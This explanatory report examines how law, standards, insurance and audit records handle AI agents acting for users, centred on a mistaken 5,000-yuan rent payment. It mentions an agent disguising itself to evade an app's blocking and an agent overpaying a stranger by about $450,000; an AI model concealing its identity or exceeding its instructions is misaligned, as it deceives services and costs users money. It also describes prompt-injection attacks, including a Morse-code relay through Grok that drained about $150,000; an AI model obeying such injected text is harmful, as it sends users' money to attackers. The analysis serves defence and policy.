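For a taxi booking, the ride-hailing company could then check that the request came from a particular agent, that the passenger had delegated this task, and that the permission covered booking but not changing the password. However, the paper focuses on agents that organizations use in their own systems. A company can require its staff's agents to carry credentials, but it is harder to get a competitor's consumer agent to identify itself to an app whose owner wants to block it.

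The center for AI standards also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, which supports industry-led standards, openly developed protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. None of this work requires Amazon to admit an agent or Perplexity to label one, but it could become influential if government buyers or large companies wrote the resulting standards into their contracts.

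### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The framework is for organizations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It is voluntary, but organizations are still responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

**Permissions.** The framework recommends that an organization first decide whether a task suits an agent, based on how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. The organization should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and be able to take it offline. Each agent should also have an identity that the organization can trace to a responsible person or department.

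This approach would let an office agent read an employee's calendar and book a taxi without having access to the whole mailbox. It is harder to apply to a phone agent that works from screenshots.

**Human approval.** The organization should set points at which a person must approve the agent's next action, especially if it is serious or irreversible, such as a payment or permanent deletion. The request should be short and clear enough for the person to judge. The framework warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system that has usually been right, and advises organizations to check whether their human oversight works.

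The Chinese group standard T/SIA065 says an agent should not make payments at all. Singapore's approach would let an agent pay for a taxi after the passenger approved the fare, which is more convenient but relies on the passenger's attention.

The framework recommends that organizations divide responsibilities among managers, developers, security staff and users, and define their suppliers' duties in contracts. It also recommends testing agents before release, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterward. Under the framework, users should know what an agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong.

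These duties are sensible for a bank that deploys an agent for its staff, but they fit a consumer's phone less well because one person can't negotiate with the phone maker, the agent provider and 50 app companies. The framework also doesn't specify whether a ride-hailing company may refuse an agent that its customer has chosen.

### Lawsuits compared with voluntary frameworks

A court can order a company to stop, and it can test claims that would go unchecked under a voluntary framework. Amazon's expert had to support the alleged security risks with evidence, and the evidence was insufficient. But courts decide only the questions that the parties bring. A year after Amazon first tried to block Comet's agent, the Ninth Circuit had interpreted one word in two anti-hacking laws. It was not asked to decide how much of the screen an agent may capture or when an agent must ask before paying.

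Lawsuits also favor companies that can afford them. Amazon could lose an appeal, amend its complaint and continue, while a small app developer might not be able to pay for the first hearing. The developer may benefit from a precedent that another company wins, but it can't control which case comes first or which facts shape the rule.

A voluntary framework can deal with permissions and approval before anyone is harmed, and it can be revised as agents change. Singapore's is particularly useful to a careful company that doesn't know where to start. It does much less to restrain a company that gains from ignoring it, because nobody has to inspect the agent or publish the results.

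The dispute over Comet's disguise shows how hard it would be to rely on voluntary standards alone. NIST could produce an excellent way for agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity would have little reason to adopt it if Amazon used it only to block Comet's agent. Agent providers would be more willing to identify their agents if app companies had to give reasons for refusing them, but neither the August ruling nor the voluntary guidance requires app companies to give reasons.

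## Liability and records when an agent acts wrongly

A user might tell an agent, "Send Zhao Min 5,000 yuan for the rent", and the agent might send the money to a stranger. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's agent as its user's tool, but that doesn't settle who pays for such a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions could legally bind its user.

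The group standard T/SIA065 would avoid the problem by keeping agents away from payments, but payment companies already offer agent payments. Alipay announced in May 2026 that it had completed 300 million of them, according to People's Daily. The analyst Wang Pengbo told Yicai that most agents still only assist with payments, so a person probably approved many of Alipay's 300 million.

### Four causes of the same mistake

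The user's first step is to ask the recipient for the money back. Article 985 of China's Civil Code lets a person who has lost money reclaim it from someone who gained it without a legal basis. This works with an honest stranger, but not with a thief who has emptied the account. In that case, the user has to seek compensation from someone else, and the best party to pursue depends on what caused the loss.

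A user may give an unclear instruction. For example, the user names Zhao Min but has two contacts with that name, and the agent picks the wrong one. The user was careless, but the agent provider could have designed the agent to ask when two contacts share a name. If the agent displayed the account details and the user approved them, the user has a weak claim.

In a **model error**, the user identified the right Zhao Min, but the agent chose someone else. The agent provider is the natural party to pay because it chose the model and decided when the agent must stop and ask. Its terms may exclude liability, but article 506 of the Civil Code voids such exclusions for property losses caused deliberately or by gross negligence. An isolated error may not amount to gross negligence, but letting an agent make payments unsupervised despite knowing that it confused contacts is much more likely to.

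In a **prompt injection**, a message in the chat contains hidden text with a new account number, and the agent pays that account. The attacker is liable but may be impossible to find. The provider can argue that no known defense stops every attack. The user can reply that the agent should therefore have asked before paying a new account.

When a payment app moves its buttons, an agent can tap the wrong contact and pay the wrong person. The app company hasn't promised agents a stable layout, especially if it never agreed to let them operate its app. The agent's provider should have made the agent recheck the recipient's name before paying. The device maker may share responsibility if its software delivered the tap late or in the wrong place.

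*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a general way to divide responsibility, using the example of an agent that misunderstands a command to call someone. The agent takes the largest share as the "driver" of the action. The user bears consequences for approving the call without noticing the mistake, and the agent's manufacturer counts as a contributor. This division would work badly in the rent case, because an agent owns nothing and can't repay 5,000 yuan. A person or company has to take on any share assigned to the agent.

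### Whether the agent's act is the user's own

Chinese civil law gives legal effect to a "declaration of intent", a statement by which someone means to create rights or duties, such as an order for goods. According to 宁, Bao Dingyurui of Renmin University suggested at the Fudan seminar that what an agent conveys on its user's instructions be treated as the user's own declaration, with possible exceptions for public safety and major personal or property interests.

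The main advantage is certainty for the other party. A hotel that accepts a booking from an agent needs to know that the guest can't cancel it just by blaming the software. *大模型代理的风险治理* (Zhang Qinyu and Wang Shuyao, 2026) similarly argues that agents mainly filter information and convert instructions, so rights and duties still depend on the relations among users, AI operators and outside services.

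The rule is harder to apply to the rent payment. The user told the agent to pay one person and it paid another, so it arguably didn't follow an instruction at all. But the bank saw only a valid payment order. If the rule protects the bank, the user bears the loss and has to pursue the agent provider. If it protects the user, the bank carries a risk it couldn't see. Attribution settles only who is bound by the transaction, so a user who is bound could still claim compensation from the provider.

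The rent illustrates Li Shigang's objection that such exceptions are vague, since 5,000 yuan may be a month's income for a pensioner and trivial for a company. Li also said the law would have to specify what happens when an exception applies. The transaction might be void, the user might have a right to cancel it, or the provider might be bound instead. A seller who doesn't know which rule applies may refuse all large orders from agents.

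A fixed sum would crudely answer the first objection. Existing law may make broad exceptions less necessary, because article 147 of the Civil Code lets people ask a court to cancel a transaction based on a serious misunderstanding. A 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court extends this to cases where a third party conveyed someone's intent wrongly. Treating an agent as such a third party would be a modest step, but Chinese courts would have to accept that a rule written for people can also cover software.

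### What payment rules and contracts already settle

China's E-Commerce Law makes the payment company bear losses from unauthorized payments unless it can prove that the user was at fault. If a payment instruction contains an error, the company must compensate the user unless it can prove that it didn't cause the error. These rules were written for online purchases, so they may not cover a private rent payment. The payment company could also avoid compensating the user by showing that the agent caused the error.

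The Payment and Clearing Association's convention on agent payments, in force since 24 August 2026, adds to these duties. Caixin Global's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) calls it the country's first industry guidelines on the subject. The convention's principle is that whoever provides the payment service is responsible for the security of the account, the transaction and the money, according to *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026). Members must verify that the user wants to pay, sign an agreement with the user that clearly assigns responsibility, and use measures such as transaction limits to prevent excessive payments.

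Xinhua adds that members must offer an easy way to turn agent payments off and notify the association before letting agents start payments on their own. But the convention is self-regulation, so it binds agent providers outside the association only through contracts with payment companies. The reports mention no duty to refund every mistaken transfer.

In the United States, Regulation E is the main rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under it, a transfer counts as authorized if the customer gave an agent login details to make payments, even if the agent exceeded its instructions (Goodwin, *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, 2026). The law firm Goodwin considers the legal position between customer and bank largely settled and sees the real risk in disputes between users and the platforms that make payments on their behalf. The Consumer Bankers Association, however, says it is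 uncertain how consumer protection rules apply to agent payments.

Regulation E also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, as the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out. This probably wouldn't apply to the rent payment, since the bank sent the money where the agent told it to.

Banks have written the strict view into their terms. In November 2026, Citi began treating anything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) lists similar changes by JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that a month before Citi's change, the bank said it didn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. The new terms therefore mainly affect customers who get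 around that restriction.

The clause on hacking may be unenforceable. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids contracts that waive the rights it gives consumers, and a customer's authorization of an agent doesn't extend to a thief who hijacks it. California is examining whether big banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

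In Britain, a payment triggered by prompt injection might not qualify for a refund under either of the usual routes. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* gives the example of a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides new bank details in an invoice, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can argue that the owner authorized the payment in advance, so the rules on unauthorized payments don't apply. The separate refund scheme for fraud covers people who were deceived into paying, but it doesn't address cases where the fraudster deceived only their software. Extending that scheme to agents would be the simplest fix, although banks would then pay for weaknesses in agents they didn't build.

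Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before the money is sent. The warning doesn't help if an agent taps past it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it provides compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money sent to the wrong account.

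### Insurance

Ordinary account insurance is also a poor fit for losses an agent causes. *网络支付账户资金损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), a policy from the Chinese insurer 众安在线, covers money that criminals take after stealing a password or security device. It excludes money the customer transferred and losses after the customer gave out the login details. An insurer could use either exclusion to deny a claim from someone who let an agent pay.

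Researchers have proposed insurance designed for agents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) would register an agent's limits in advance, such as a maximum sum and a list of permitted recipients, and compare each payment with them. The paper describes two real losses:

- An attacker got the chatbot Grok to decode a message in Morse code and pass the hidden instruction to a bot with access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The bot sent the attacker about $150,000.
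- An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about $450,000 in tokens by mistake. The stranger had asked for about $320.

A spending cap could have caught both payments, and claims would be much easier to settle because the insurer wouldn't need to find out why the agent made them. But if both people named Zhao Min are on the permitted list, paying the wrong one doesn't break any registered limit.

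Another proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, would combine insurance with escrow, in which a third party holds money until the agent completes the task. Lichtenberg (2026), in *当AI智能体因幻觉导致你蒙受经济损失时,该如何应对?*, reports that researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other organizations published it in April. Escrow would give the user time to notice a mistake but would be cumbersome for small everyday payments.

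### When a dispute becomes a crime

An app company that finds an agent getting around its defenses could go to the police instead of suing. Article 285 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who obtain data from computer systems by intrusion or similar technical means, if the circumstances are serious. It also covers people who supply tools for this. Under a 2011 judicial interpretation, 5,000 yuan in illegal gains or 10,000 yuan in losses is enough to count as serious, and a popular agent could quickly exceed those amounts.

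Some speakers at the Fudan seminar warned against treating competition between platforms as a crime. They wanted civil and administrative law to handle most cases, and criminal law to apply only to serious ones, such as bulk, malicious evasion of fraud controls, theft of protected data or interference with a system's operation.

The argument for involving the police earlier is that a civil judgment means little to an anonymous developer with no assets. That is convincing for someone who sells software to control thousands of fake accounts. It is much weaker for a known company whose assistant compares prices for its user, because civil courts haven't yet settled whether the assistant needs the app's consent, and a developer shouldn't face prison while that question is open.

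Honestly misreading a name is not a crime, so only the prompt injection clearly calls for a criminal investigation of the rent payment. The seminar's experts noted that even then, the longer chain of authorization makes it harder to secure evidence and establish the facts.

### What the record must contain

*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) explains why a receipt isn't enough. A payment can pass every check and then lose its authorization before the bank sends it, because the customer has withdrawn permission. Two payments can also each fit within a limit and exceed it together. The record therefore has to cover several moments:

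1. **Instruction.** The user's exact words, the time and any standing limits.
2. **Permission.** The agent's identity, the model version, the permission it used and whether that permission was still valid at the moment of payment.
3. **Action.** The recipient, account and amount on the screen, and where the agent tapped. For an agent-app interface, this would be the function and its inputs.
4. **Confirmation.** What the user saw before approving, and proof that a person approved it. A tap alone isn't proof, because the agent can tap too.
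5. **Outcome.** Whether the payment went through, and any error or fraud warning.

With these items, an investigator could usually tell the four causes apart:

| Cause | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | Two contacts match the user's words, and the agent didn't ask |
| Model error | The instruction and screen were clear, but the agent chose another recipient |
| Prompt injection | The new account number first appears in text from outside |
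| Changed screen | The agent chose the right recipient, but the tap landed on something else |

In its convention, the payment association asks members to explore a similar tamper-proof chain of evidence, covering the user's authorization, the model's decision, the payment instruction and the risk controls. The evidence of the model's decision is the least reliable part, since a model's explanation of its choice may not match the process that produced it.

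### Who should hold it

No single party is well placed to hold the whole record. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the user authorized. The agent provider has the instruction and the screenshots, but it may also be the party the user wants to sue. The user could lose the phone or delete an embarrassing entry.

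T/SIA065-2025 requires activity records but sets no retention period for them and doesn't call for protection against tampering. It also calls for agents to process sensitive data on the device where possible and to let users delete their personal information. Chi Cheng, the King & Wood Mallesons lawyer, told the Fudan seminar that providers should keep complete operation logs. If a complete log means a screenshot of every step, the provider would build up an archive of its users' chats, including messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. But if the provider deletes each screenshot immediately, nobody can later show what screen content the model received.

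A better arrangement would divide the record among the phone, the provider and the bank. The phone would keep an encrypted image of the payment details and the text that the agent read during the task, and delete both when the dispute period ends. The provider would keep the instruction, the model version and a digital fingerprint of the phone's file, which would reveal any later changes to the file without revealing its contents. The bank would keep the payment order and the user's confirmation.

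The phone's copy of the record would be missing any payment pages that block screenshots. The payment company would have to supply those details, and it has little reason to do so for an agent it never agreed to let into its app.
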